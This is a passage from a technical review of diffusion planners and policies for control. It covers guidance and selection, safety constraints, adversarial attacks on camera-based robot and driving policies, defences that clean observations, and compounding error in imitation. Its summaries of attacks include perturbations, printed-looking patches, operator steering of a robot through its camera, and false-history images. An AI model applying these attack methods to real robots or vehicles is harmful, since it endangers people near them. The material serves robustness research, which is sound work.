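The comparison was repeated on eight tasks in which a simulated hand opens doors, hammers nails, turns a pen and moves a ball. Without guidance or selection, the planner scored 60.9 on average. Classifier guidance, the kind that Diffuser uses, raised the average only to 62.0, while classifier-free guidance raised it to 67.7 and selection to 69.5.

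Lu and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the data contain many near-optimal trajectories. Most of the Kitchen data are mediocre, so 50 samples may not include an excellent plan, whereas guidance can steer towards one. The maze data contain plenty of good routes. This fits the trade-off between typical and unusual plans, but the comparison does not isolate it. Selection also takes much more computation, and its critic scores clean plans, which is easier than scoring noisy ones.

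Besides limiting how likely any one plan can become, selection limits how far the whole distribution of plans can move from p. If the planner keeps the plan with the highest predicted return out of N, the distribution q of chosen plans satisfies

KL(q‖p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

The limit follows from ranking all plans under p by predicted return. A plan that outranks a fraction u of them becomes N · uᴺ⁻¹ times as likely after selection. If there are no ties, the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen plans equals the right-hand side, and ties can only lower that average. With 50 candidates the limit is 2.93, however wrong the critic's scores are.

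Guidance has no such limit. In the earlier example with normally distributed returns and guide errors, the KL divergence from p is 2.5α², where α is the guidance scale. At α = 1 it is 2.5, slightly less than for selection from 50 plans. At α = 2 it is 10, and a planner that only selects would need about 60,000 candidates to match that.

The bound applies to each choice separately, so frequent replanning weakens the protection. In the earlier example with three plans, selecting from 50 candidates raises the chance of the disastrous plan from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent. If an agent replans 200 times with the same chance each time, it has a 63 per cent chance of choosing that plan at least once, compared with 2 per cent without selection. Each choice may commit the agent to only one action, but a single action can sometimes do harm.

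### How tuning can hide exploitation

The most direct way to test for exploitation would be to raise the guidance scale in steps and plot the guide's predicted return alongside the actual return. The scores above come from planners with tuned settings, so they do not show where the two diverge.

Lu and colleagues tuned the classifier guidance scale for each task, from 0.001 to 10. For classifier-free guidance, they also tuned the requested return. Lee and colleagues searched for the best guidance strengths by running 10 to 15 test episodes in the simulator.

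Such a search will reject a scale at which the planner severely exploits its guide, because the real return there is low. A designer with only recorded data cannot run this search. The published scores therefore measure how well guidance works once someone has found a safe scale, which is an easier setting than the offline one these planners are meant for.

### A statistical gate

In *Calibrated LRT Guidance for Offline Diffusion Policies*, Sun and Cheng (2026) tried to replace hand-tuned guidance with a statistical test. They worked with a diffusion policy, so their results apply to planners only by analogy.

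The policy makes two predictions at each denoising step. One comes from a part of the network trained on all recorded actions, and the other from a part trained on the best 20 per cent, as ranked by a learned critic. The sampler starts from the general prediction μ and moves towards the prediction for good actions, μ⁺, by a fraction β:

mean = μ + β(μ⁺ − μ)

The fraction depends on a running total called the log-likelihood ratio. After drawing the next noisy action a, the sampler adds

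(‖a − μ‖² − ‖a − μ⁺‖²) / (2σ²)

to the total. Suppose μ is 0, μ⁺ is 1 and σ is 1. An action of 0.8 adds 0.3 and an action of 0.2 subtracts 0.3. As the total approaches a threshold, a gate opens smoothly and β rises.

Sun and Cheng set the threshold by running the sampler on 3,000 to 5,000 test cases from held-out data and choosing a value that the total exceeds in only a fraction α of them, where the designer picks α. With 5,000 cases, this procedure guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of exceeding the threshold is at most α + 0.019. That bound is informative when α is 0.1 but weak when α is 0.001, because the bound is then 20 times α.

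The guarantee limits how often the gate opens but doesn't limit how often the policy chooses a bad action. Calibration and deployment use the same sampler, so on similar states the total will exceed the threshold at a rate of about α in deployment too. The supposed evidence that an action is good comes from the sampler's own random draws. A small α keeps the policy close to imitating all the data, including its mediocre parts.

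Sun and Cheng derive further bounds on unfamiliar actions and on real returns, but both bounds need a stronger assumption, that the policy almost always stays within the data when the gate is closed. The bound on returns also depends on the critic's largest errors inside and outside the data, which a designer cannot measure from recordings.

They compared the gate with ordinary guidance by the critic on six locomotion data sets. They counted an action as unfamiliar if it was unusually far from the actions recorded in the 50 most similar states.

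| Data set | Return, gate | Return, critic guidance | Unfamiliar actions, gate | Unfamiliar actions, critic guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 329 | 363 | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 558 | 598 | 1.1% | 13.1% |
| Walker, medium-replay | 315 | 373 | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Hopper, medium | 744 | 1,176 | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 3,526 | 4,404 | 3.6% | 5.1% |
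| Walker, medium | 568 | 2,282 | 10.8% | 5.3% |

The gate reduced unfamiliar actions on five of the six data sets, though only barely on one, and increased them on the sixth. It lowered the return on all six, by 7 to 75 per cent. Combining the gate with critic guidance gave the highest average return on every data set, but the lead over critic guidance alone was always smaller than the spread between random seeds.

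An unfamiliar action is not necessarily a mistake. On the half-cheetah replay data, critic guidance chose unfamiliar actions more than ten times as often as the gate and still achieved a slightly higher return. Sun and Cheng selected the settings in this table by their real return, so the comparison does not show how badly critic guidance fails when it is too strong.

### Guiding by the worst outcomes

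Guidance towards high average return can favour a plan that usually does well but occasionally fails disastrously. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) instead uses a critic that predicts the whole distribution of a plan's returns. It then steers by a measure of the bad outcomes, such as *conditional value at risk*, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

Suppose one plan always returns 10, while another returns 20 in 95 per cent of cases and −100 in the rest. The risky plan has the higher average, 14. But in the worst tenth of its cases, half return −100 and half return 20, so its conditional value at risk at that level is −40, compared with 10 for the safe plan, and risk-sensitive guidance steers towards the safe plan.

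*RS-Diffuser* reports higher returns, better worst-case results and fewer safety violations on risk-sensitive versions of D4RL tasks and in robot navigation. The method addresses randomness in the environment, such as a floor that is sometimes slippery. It does not by itself protect against a critic whose predictions are confident but wrong, because the planner can exploit errors in a predicted tail just as it can exploit errors in a predicted average. For example, if the critic has learned that a solid wall has a gap, it may predict a high return for a path through the wall even in the worst case.

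### Constraints that plans must satisfy

When designers know exactly what a plan must avoid, they can make it a constraint instead of relying on a learned score. In 2023, Xiao and colleagues introduced SafeDiffuser, which enforces such constraints during denoising with *control barrier functions* from control theory. The designer supplies a function b that is positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. For a round obstacle, b could be the distance from its centre minus its radius.

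At each denoising step, the planner changes the proposed update as little as it can while keeping b from falling too fast. Suppose a planned position is 0.2 units outside the obstacle, and the rule allows b to fall by at most half its current value in one step. If the diffusion model and the guide together would move the position 0.3 units towards the obstacle, the planner shortens the move to 0.1. The position stays outside, no matter how high a return the guide predicts for going through. Many positions start inside the obstacle because the plan begins as random noise, and the rule has to push them out before denoising ends.

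A barrier gives a stronger guarantee than a penalty because it overrides the other gradients, whereas a penalty only adds another gradient to be balanced against them. In Lee and Choi's comparison, the wall penalty used explicit circles placed over the walls, yet it reduced the share of failed pairs only from 0.50 to 0.49 with ten plans and from 0.66 to 0.61 with thirty. Lee and Choi suspect that the complicated shape of the free space also made the penalty less effective.

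A barrier requires extra computation, since the planner has to solve a small optimisation problem at every denoising step. When the start and goal are on opposite sides of an obstacle, the barrier can also leave part of the plan stuck against the obstacle's edge, with a jump to the next position that no agent can make, even though every planned position is safe. To make such traps less common, Xiao and colleagues relax the constraint early in denoising and enforce it fully only towards the end.

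The guarantee covers only the constraints the designer has specified. If b is checked only at the planned positions, the straight line between two of them can still cut through a thin wall. Constraints on positions do not ensure that the planned actions produce those positions, or correct a guide that scores some other harmful outcome too highly. The barrier also depends on an accurate map and on the agent's true position, which a planner has to estimate from its sensors.

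## Whether plans survive corrupted or attacked observations

A diffusion planner is trained to remove noise that has been added to the trajectory it must generate. The observation enters separately, as a condition that the trajectory must fit, and in ordinary training that condition is always correct. The model therefore learns to correct the plan while relying on the observation, so this training does not necessarily prepare it for a noisy sensor.

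### One wrong number in the first column

Suppose again that the sensor places the point in the maze 0.3 units too far left, so that Diffuser restores a false position in the first column after every denoising step. A plan with only two positions is enough to show what happens next. Let s₀ be the fixed position and s₁ the next one, and suppose that in the recordings s₁ differs from s₀ by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the noisy value of s₁ is x, the best estimate of its clean value is

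ŝ₁ = s₀ + k · (x/√a − s₀), with k = 0.05² / (0.05² + (1 − a)/a)

where a is the share of the original variance that survives the noise, as before. The estimate gives a weight of k to the half-finished plan and 1 − k to the observation.

When a is 0.64, the half-finished plan's weight, k, is only 0.004, so the estimate moves almost the full 0.3 to the left with the observation. The weight rises to 20 per cent when a is 0.99 and 96 per cent when a is 0.9999. By then the plan cannot correct the sensor error, because the earlier steps have already moved x to the left by the same 0.3. More denoising steps would not help, since the first column reintroduces the error each time.

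In a maze, the other end of the plan is fixed at the goal. If the path between the two ends behaves like a random walk, the average error falls linearly from 0.3 at the start to 0.15 halfway and zero at the goal. The later part of the plan may be fine, but the agent has to execute the beginning first.

Fixing the first column amounts to assuming that the sensor's errors have zero variance. A system that allowed for sensor errors would react less to them. Suppose the agent's present position can be predicted from its last position and action with an error variance of 0.01, and the sensor's error variance is 0.09. The best estimate then moves only a tenth of the way from the prediction to the reading, which is 0.03 if the two differ by 0.3.

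Random errors also partly cancel as the agent replans from new readings, whereas an attacker can push every reading the same way. Camera images make this easier because they contain so many numbers, 21,168 for a colour picture of 84 by 84 pixels. If a network added these numbers up with weights of equal size, small changes with well-chosen signs would shift the total about 145 times as much as equally small changes with random signs. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a policy can withstand random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

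### Attacks on diffusion policies

Most published attacks target diffusion policies that work from camera images. In these policies, a network called the *encoder* turns each image into a list of features, which the denoiser receives at every denoising step. The denoiser uses these features without checking whether they are accurate, although they don't overwrite any part of the plan.

*Diffusion Policy Attacker* (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) tested such policies on six simulated manipulation tasks. The attacker knew the network's weights and could change each colour value by up to 3 per cent of its range. It either computed a new perturbation for each picture or used a single one for all of them. The table gives results under the stronger of two attacks in each case, for policies that learned from skilled demonstrators.

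| Task | No attack | Random noise | One fixed perturbation | New perturbation each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block onto a target | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Lift a cube | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Put a can in a bin | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first row shows how much of the target the block covered, and the other rows show success rates. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the small drops under random noise may be due to chance.

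Part of the robustness that the long denoising chain seemed to provide was due to a weak attack, as in the early tests of DiffPure. An attack on the final action took about 67 seconds to compute, and the policy still lifted the cube in 52 per cent of runs. Another attack took under two seconds and cut that to 2 per cent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the encoder is the part under attack, because successful attacks changed its features much more than random noise did. That shows where the disturbance enters, but a different denoiser might have been less affected by the same features.

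They also placed printed-looking patches on the simulated table, covering about 5 per cent of the picture. One policy's success rate with the can fell from 98 to 16 per cent, while another policy of the same design still lifted the cube every time. On the hardest task, hanging a tool on a stand, even a patch of random colours cut one policy's success rate from 86 to 12 per cent. Such a policy may therefore fail around any unfamiliar object, even without an attacker.

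### Diffusion policies against other imitators

To test whether diffusion makes a policy more or less vulnerable, researchers must attack other policies in the same way. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five methods that learn by imitating demonstrations. The attacker again knew the weights, but had to apply the same perturbation to every image from a given camera, changing pixel values by at most 6.25 per cent of their range. Each entry gives the success rate before and after the attack, over 150 runs.

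| Policy | How it chooses actions | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla behaviour cloning | Predicts the action directly | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM | Predicts a mixture of likely actions from past pictures | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| IBC | Searches for the action that a learned function rates best | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
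| VQ-BeT | Picks from a learned vocabulary of short action sequences | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |
| Diffusion policy | Denoises a short action sequence | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |

On the easiest task, the diffusion policy held up much better than the two older methods, but so did VQ-BeT, which does not use diffusion. The gap between the diffusion policy and VQ-BeT is far smaller than the spread between random seeds, which was about 0.35 for both. On the harder tasks, the attack made every policy that had worked without it fail almost completely.

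Kalra and colleagues suggest that randomness in choosing actions helps some policies, but that in a diffusion policy the fixed perturbation carries consistently through the whole denoising chain. They did not test either explanation separately. The comparison is also not fully even, despite the shared size limit, because the attacker tried to increase each policy's own training loss, which may cause failure more effectively for some methods than for others.

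The diffusion policy did better when the attacker had prepared the perturbation on a different kind of policy. On the square-nut task, it succeeded in 87 to 93 per cent of runs, compared with 96 per cent with random noise. Success fell to 12 per cent when the attacker had used another diffusion policy with the same design but different weights. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker knows the type of policy. On the can task, however, even a perturbation made for vanilla behaviour cloning reduced the diffusion policy's success to 31 per cent.

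### Steering a robot through its camera

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could steer a robot by altering the camera input to its policy. The attacker knew the policy's weights and could insert a patch covering a quarter of the image. Each patch biased the policy's actions in one direction, and the attacker switched between patches while watching the robot.

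Four researchers each made ten attempts per task to bring the robot to a target that only the operator could see and that differed from the policy's own. The tasks were pushing a block, flying a simulated drone, navigating a simulated building and driving a real wheeled robot. All 40 attempts on each task succeeded, though with that many trials the true success rate on a task could still be as low as about 91 per cent. The patch was digital even when the robot was real, so the experiment does not show that a printed sticker would work.

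Individual patches were less reliable than these results suggest. In the simulated building, they shifted the planned actions in the intended direction for only 66 to 70 per cent of pictures. The operators made up for this by watching the robot and steering it towards the wrong target. Receding-horizon control normally lets a robot correct its own drift, but here each new plan gave the operators another chance to steer it.

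Yin and colleagues also tested whether more denoising would remove the bias. The attack shifted the block-pushing policy's actions about as far with 20 denoising steps (152 pixels) as with 3 (140 pixels). This fits the two-position example, where each step receives the same false condition. Giving the policy the agent's true position, which the attacker could not alter, made almost no difference.

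All the policies in these tests used diffusion or flow matching, a closely related technique that also turns noise into data in steps. The results therefore show that attackers can take over diffusion policies, but not whether these policies are more vulnerable than others.

### Driving planners and their scoring heads

Planners for self-driving cars are closer to the generate-and-select planners of earlier sections. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked one diffusion planner, DiffusionDrive, and three versions of GTRS, which chooses from a fixed vocabulary of thousands of trajectories. All four turn camera pictures into map-like features, rate candidate trajectories with a learned *scoring head* and return the highest-rated one without then checking whether it is safe.

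The attacker knew the weights and altered only the front camera images. One attack computed a new perturbation for each image, changing colour values by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The other used a single patch, digitally placed on nearby vehicles. The tests used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives in which other traffic does not react to the planned path. The table shows the percentage of scenes with a collision that was the planner's fault, before and after each attack.

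| Planner | New perturbation each time | Patch on vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 → 38.4 | 1.3 → 13.6 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 → 50.7 | 9.3 → 10.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 → 45.0 | 2.6 → 9.1 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 → 25.8 | 0.7 → 2.9 |

The diffusion planner shows no special resistance to attack. Under the stronger attack, its collision rate rose by about as much as those of two of the vocabulary planners, and under the patch it rose the most. Under the stronger attack, GTRS-Dense was the hardest to push into collisions. Its 16,384 candidates give an attacker plenty of bad ones to promote, but it also combines several separate safety predictions.

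Bouzidi and colleagues also report that their stronger attack succeeded against every planner, but their measure of success is too loose to be useful. In one recorded drive, a patch of random colours had a 100 per cent success rate against GTRS-Aug without changing the collision rate.

They identify the scoring head as the weak part. This follows from the design of the GTRS planners, whose candidate trajectories do not depend on the camera, so an altered image can change the result only by changing the scores. The error may still begin in the encoder, which supplies features to the scoring head. The weak part is less clear in DiffusionDrive, which starts from fixed candidates but refines them in two denoising steps before scoring them. An attack could make it choose a bad candidate or distort a good one during refinement.

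Two comparisons also suggest that attacks on DiffusionDrive work through its scoring head. Under the same limit on pixel changes, an attack on the denoising loss raised the collision rate to only 21 per cent, while an attack aimed directly at dangerous trajectories raised it to 38 per cent. An attack that changed the encoder's features as much as possible had almost no effect, so a large change in the features does little harm unless it favours a worse trajectory. However, these attacks reach the same parts of the planner and differ only in their aims, so they don't isolate the scoring head. An experimenter could test the parts separately by giving altered images to the scoring head and clean ones to the denoiser, then swapping them.

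### Denoising the observation first

If a planner's denoiser treats the observation as correct, a designer can add a second denoiser to clean the observation first. DMBP (Diffusion Model–Based Predictor), which appeared in 2024, applies the idea behind image purification to control. It uses a diffusion model to reconstruct the true state from recent, possibly corrupted observations, then passes the result to an ordinary policy.

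According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), DMBP withstands random noise and several attacks designed to change the policy's actions or lower their value. But users must set the number of denoising steps by hand for each type and strength of noise. As with image purification, the right amount of denoising depends on the size of the corruption, which users will not know in advance in a real attack.

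DMBP also has trouble with a constant offset. If every position reading is 0.3 too far left, the history looks like a normal trajectory in a slightly different place. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* found that DMBP alone relies on true initial states and performs poorly in this setting. The paper therefore adds a forecasting model that estimates and removes the offset before DMBP handles the remaining noise.

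False observations can also be realistic. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to attack agents that take images as input. The attack, SHIFT, has two versions. One edits the current scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. The other shows the agent a false history, such as one where the car has already passed the crossing. The attacker is unusually well informed, with access to the policy, its defences and the true state at every moment.

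In Freeway, an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, an undefended agent scored 34.1 points without an attack. An agent using DP-DQN, a defence that combines a diffusion denoiser with a cautious policy, scored 28.5 to 29.4 points under conventional attacks that changed each pixel by up to 15 out of 255, but the SHIFT attack did far more damage.

| Defence in Freeway | Edited scene | False history |
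|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| DP-DQN (diffusion) | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP (diffusion) | 22.0 | 19.2 |

SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN change how the policy learns instead of cleaning its observations. The diffusion defences did slightly better when the attacker edited the scene, but DP-DQN was the worst of the five when the attacker supplied a false history. The results are averages over ten runs, so gaps of one or two points mean little.

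In a driving simulator, the undefended agent scored 40.3 without an attack. DMBP scored 20.8 with edited scenes and 6.2 with a false history. The defence did better in some cases when attacks were less frequent. In Freeway, DMBP scored 31.0 points when the attacker edited only a quarter of the scenes.

A denoiser fails here because it moves unlikely observations towards likely ones, and a picture of an empty crossing is already likely. Sun and colleagues found that an anomaly detector scored SHIFT's pictures as more normal than those from conventional attacks. The edited scene may still conflict with what the agent saw a moment earlier, since pedestrians rarely disappear from one moment to the next. A false history has no such conflict, but the agent could expose it with a single true observation, for instance from a sensor that the attacker does not control.

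### Planners that search with a world model

Another point of comparison is the *world model*, a learned dynamics model that a planner can use to optimise trajectories. World models often predict features of the next image instead of the image itself.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) attacks planning with one such model, LeWorldModel, on the task of pushing a T-shaped block. The planner receives a picture of the desired result, and the attacker alters only that picture. Changing each colour value by up to 4 out of 255 reduced success from 87.0 to 32.3 per cent over 300 runs. With a limit of 8, success fell to 21.3 per cent, and in 65 per cent of runs the block ended closer to the attacker's target than to the real one. Random noise of the same size did no harm. When the planner was given a clean picture of the wrong goal, it succeeded in 18.3 per cent of runs, so the nearly invisible attack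 did almost as much damage as replacing the goal. Diffuser is exposed to the same kind of error in a maze, where it fixes the goal in the last column of its plan.

In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) attacked four world models, including LeWorldModel. Some attacks made the encoder mistake one state for another, so the planner solved the wrong problem. Another disrupted the features and was highly effective at making planners fail. Dino WM, which also receives the true state from the environment, resisted the mistaken-state attack better than the other models but had no such advantage against feature disruption.

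Altered pictures also cause errors in systems that use a world model to judge plans. In one test, r2Dreamer, another of the models, compared two action sequences for a simulated arm that has to reach a target, one suited to the arm's real state and the other to a different state. With clean pictures, the model predicted an average return of 18.6 for the right sequence and 6.0 for the wrong one. With altered pictures, it ranked the wrong sequence higher in 90 per cent of cases.

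Rathbun and colleagues prove that if the encoder gives the same features for two states in which the same action has different results, no predictor can be right about both. Experiments supported this, as training the predictor on attacked pictures helped little or not at all. Retraining the encoder to give altered pictures nearly the same features as the originals almost fully restored planning with Dino WM and LeWorldModel. In the r2Dreamer test, this retraining cut the share of wrong rankings from 90 to 15 per cent.

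The same reasoning applies to diffusion. If two pictures produce the same features, a denoiser that receives only those features generates plans from the same distribution for both. Training the denoiser to resist perturbations, as Briglia and colleagues did for image models, cannot recover information that the encoder has lost. A more robust encoder might therefore protect diffusion policies too, but none of these studies tested this.

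These studies also do not establish whether a diffusion planner is easier or harder to fool than a planner that searches with a world model. Both sets of experiments include block pushing, but the LeWorldModel experiments altered the goal picture and counted successes, while Chen and colleagues altered the camera pictures and measured how much of the target the block covered. Matched comparisons exist for short-horizon imitation policies, driving planners and defences that clean observations. None of these studies attacked Diffuser or another planner that fixes its first state, so the claim that a false first state spoils the plan is inferred from how Diffuser works, not from a measured success rate.

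## Whether diffusion keeps small errors from building up

Compounding errors can take an agent off course even when its sensors are accurate and nobody is attacking it. How quickly the errors grow depends on both the system the agent controls and the planner.

### How a small error grows

Let dₜ be the agent's distance from its intended path at step t, and suppose that every action adds a new error e. In the simplest case,

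dₜ₊₁ = ρ · dₜ + e

where ρ is the factor by which the system multiplies an existing deviation. If ρ is below 1, deviations shrink by themselves, as when a ball rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. If ρ is above 1, they grow, like the tilt of a pole balanced on its end. The table gives the deviation for an error of 0.001 per step.

| ρ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
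| 0.9 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 0.016 | 1.16 | 138 |

An agent that observes and replans can correct the deviation. If it corrects a deviation d by adding −k · d at each step, the deviation is multiplied by ρ − k per step instead of ρ. With ρ at 1.1 and k at 0.3, that factor is 0.8 and the deviation never exceeds 0.005. If the agent instead removes the whole deviation but only every eighth step, the deviation reaches 0.011 between corrections.

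A learned policy has to get this correction right in states where it has few training examples. If ρ is 0.9 and the policy corrects in the wrong direction, with k at −0.2, the factor rises to 1.1 and the correction makes a stable system unstable.

### Errors in the plan and errors in the motion

Janner and colleagues claim that Diffuser avoids compounding error in the plan, not in the motion that results from carrying it out. Diffuser denoises all the states in a plan together, so no state depends on a finished prediction of the one before it. The plan can still be inconsistent, because Diffuser's actions in the maze did not lead to the states paired with them.

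Even a perfect plan does not keep the agent on course. If ρ is 1.1 and the agent starts 0.001 units from where the plan begins, it will be 0.12 units off after following the planned actions for 50 steps without observing again. Staying on course depends on the *closed loop*, the repeated cycle of observing and acting. A good closed loop can also make up for a poor plan, as the hand-written controller did in the maze.

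Diffusion policies make it easier to study the closed loop separately because they generate actions without predicting future states, so errors can't accumulate in predicted states. If these policies resist compounding error, it must be because of how they respond to new observations.

### Diffusion Policy on a real robot

The best-known evidence comes from Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*. They trained a robot arm on 136 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target and then moving clear of it. A trial counted as a success if the block covered the target at least as well as in the worst human demonstration. Over 20 trials, the diffusion policy succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Among the other imitation methods, LSTM-GMM succeeded 20 per cent of the time at best, and IBC never succeeded.

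In a separate episode, Chi and colleagues disturbed the diffusion policy in three ways:

- They waved a hand in front of one camera for three seconds. The arm jittered but stayed on course.
- They shifted the block while the arm was making fine adjustments. The arm started pushing from the opposite side.
- They moved the block after the arm had finished pushing and was leaving. The arm turned back and returned the block to the target.

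The demonstrations did not include the last of these recoveries. In another task, the robot poured sauce on pizza dough and spread it. Chi and colleagues moved the dough by hand and report that the policy responded well.

These tests showed that a diffusion policy could recover from a visible disturbance on real hardware. They give no recovery rate, and Chi and colleagues did not disturb the other policies for comparison. The 95 per cent figure comes from undisturbed trials. Blocking the camera also tests resistance to corrupted inputs more than to compounding error.

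The same policy did not always recover from its mistakes. When two arms had to unroll a mat, it succeeded in 15 of 20 trials. The main failures began with a missed grasp, after which the policy often got stuck repeating the same movement.

### Action chunking and reaction speed

Besides using diffusion, Diffusion Policy differed from rival methods by using *action chunking*, which means predicting a sequence of actions and executing several of them before observing again.

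Chunking helps when a demonstrator has paused. A policy that predicts one action at a time may learn to stay still in response to a certain image. While the arm stays still, the image doesn't change, so the policy can remain stuck. A chunk can include the movement that follows the pause. On the real robot, LSTM-GMM got stuck near the block in 8 of 20 trials, which Chi and colleagues attribute partly to pauses in the data.

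Executing actions in chunks slows the policy's reactions. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight actions at a time worked best on most of their simulated tasks. At the real robot's rate of ten commands per second, eight actions would last 0.8 seconds, during which the policy could not respond if someone moved the block. Shorter chunks let the policy react faster but make its movement less consistent.

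Whether errors build up also depends on the type of command. In the simulated tests, Diffusion Policy used position commands and the rival policies used velocity commands, because each method used the type that suited it best. If every velocity command is wrong by 1 millimetre per step in the same direction, the arm is 8 millimetres off after eight steps, whereas a 1-millimetre error in every position command leaves it only 1 millimetre off. Chi and colleagues suggest this is one reason position control worked better for their policy.

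### When errors have to grow

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, ask when imitation can avoid compounding error. Their learner sees an expert's demonstrations but does not know the dynamics and cannot try out actions. They compare the learner's error on states the expert visits with its error when it acts on its own.

Simchowitz and colleagues' main result concerns *simple policies*, which respond smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. They construct a family of problems in which deviations die out, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. A learner can imitate the expert accurately on the demonstrated states, but for any method that produces a simple policy, the error grows in at least one of these problems by a factor of at least 1.05 per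 step, or about 130 over 100 steps, up to a limit.

A version of their example shows why. It has two possible systems, A and B, and deviations can occur in two directions. The demonstrations only show deviations in the second direction, and the expert responds to these in the same way in both systems. In system A, this response also removes an interaction between the two directions that had kept the system stable. The learner must therefore respond correctly to deviations in the first direction too. Suppose the example's one free parameter is 0.2 and the learner responds to a deviation d in the first direction with a push of r · d. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.2 + r in system A and by r − 0.95 in system B.

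| Response r | Growth per step in A | Growth per step in B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 (the expert's response in A) | 0 | 2.15 |
| −0.125 (best compromise) | 1.075 | 1.075 |
| 0.95 (the expert's response in B) | 2.15 | 0 |

The growth column omits the sign. System A needs r below −0.2 and system B needs r above −0.05, so no single response works for both, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. Even the best compromise multiplies the deviation by about 1,400 over 100 steps. A learner that did nothing would be safe but would not be imitating the expert.

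The worst case is harsher if the system is unstable without the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the error doubles at every step, up to a limit, for every possible policy, including diffusion policies and policies with memory. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million. These examples rule out a general guarantee that a diffusion model trained only on demonstrations will prevent compounding error, though they do not mean that every unstable robot will fail.

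Better data can avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary imitation keeps error growth modest if the expert corrects deviations and the demonstrations cover a wide enough area around the usual path. In the example, a few small pushes in the first direction would show whether the expert responds with −1.2 or 0.95. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) recommend collecting such data by adding noise to some of the expert's actions.

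They also prove that chunking keeps a learned policy stable if the system is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and a policy's wrong correction raises the factor to 1.1. If that correction affects only the first of eight actions, the deviation after the whole chunk is 1.1 × 0.9⁷, or 0.53 times its original size. Observing less often helps here because the policy has fewer chances to make a wrong correction. In an unstable system with ρ at 1.1, the same eight steps without feedback would more than double an existing deviation.

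Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a difficult but stable system of this kind. Errors compounded severely for an ordinary network trained to predict the expert's action. A diffusion policy did better, and diffusion policies with chunks of four or eight actions did better still. However, random actions eventually beat every learned policy, because the system was stable enough to recover from them. During training, the ordinary network's error in the simulated runs rose while its error on held-out demonstrations fell.

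### Replacing diffusion with regression

To find out whether diffusion causes the improvement, researchers must change only the training method. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) did this on 28 benchmarks, mostly simulated robot tasks. It compared flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, with plain regression, which predicts an action in one pass and is trained to minimise squared error. Both methods used the same networks, data and action chunks.

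Regression came within 5 per cent of flow matching's success rate on most tasks. The larger gaps were mainly on high-precision tasks such as Tool-Hang, in which a robot assembles a stand and hangs a tool on it. Chunk length also mattered a lot, and regression with longer chunks could beat flow matching with shorter ones.

Pan and colleagues then looked for the part of flow matching that helps on the precise tasks. Their *minimal iterative policy*, or MIP, makes a first guess at the action and refines it once:

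a₁ = π(o, 0, 0)

a₂ = π(o, 0.9 · a₁, 0.9)

Here π is the network and o is the observation. The second input is a draft of the action, and the third indicates how finished the draft is. During training, the network learns to predict the expert's action from an empty draft and from a mixture of 90 per cent expert action and 10 per cent noise. MIP uses no randomness when it acts. Because it is trained to predict an average action, it does not learn the distribution of possible actions.

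The table compares it with policies that have only some of these features, on Tool-Hang with a U-Net.

| Policy | Noise in training | Trained refinement | Learns a distribution | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | No | No | No | 46% |
| Straight flow | Yes | No | No | 54% |
| Residual regression | No | Yes | No | 33% |
| MIP | Yes | Yes | No | 74% |
| Flow matching, nine steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | 66% |

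Noise and refinement helped when combined, but neither helped much alone. Pan and colleagues argue that the noise prepares the network to refine imperfect drafts, as it must when it acts.

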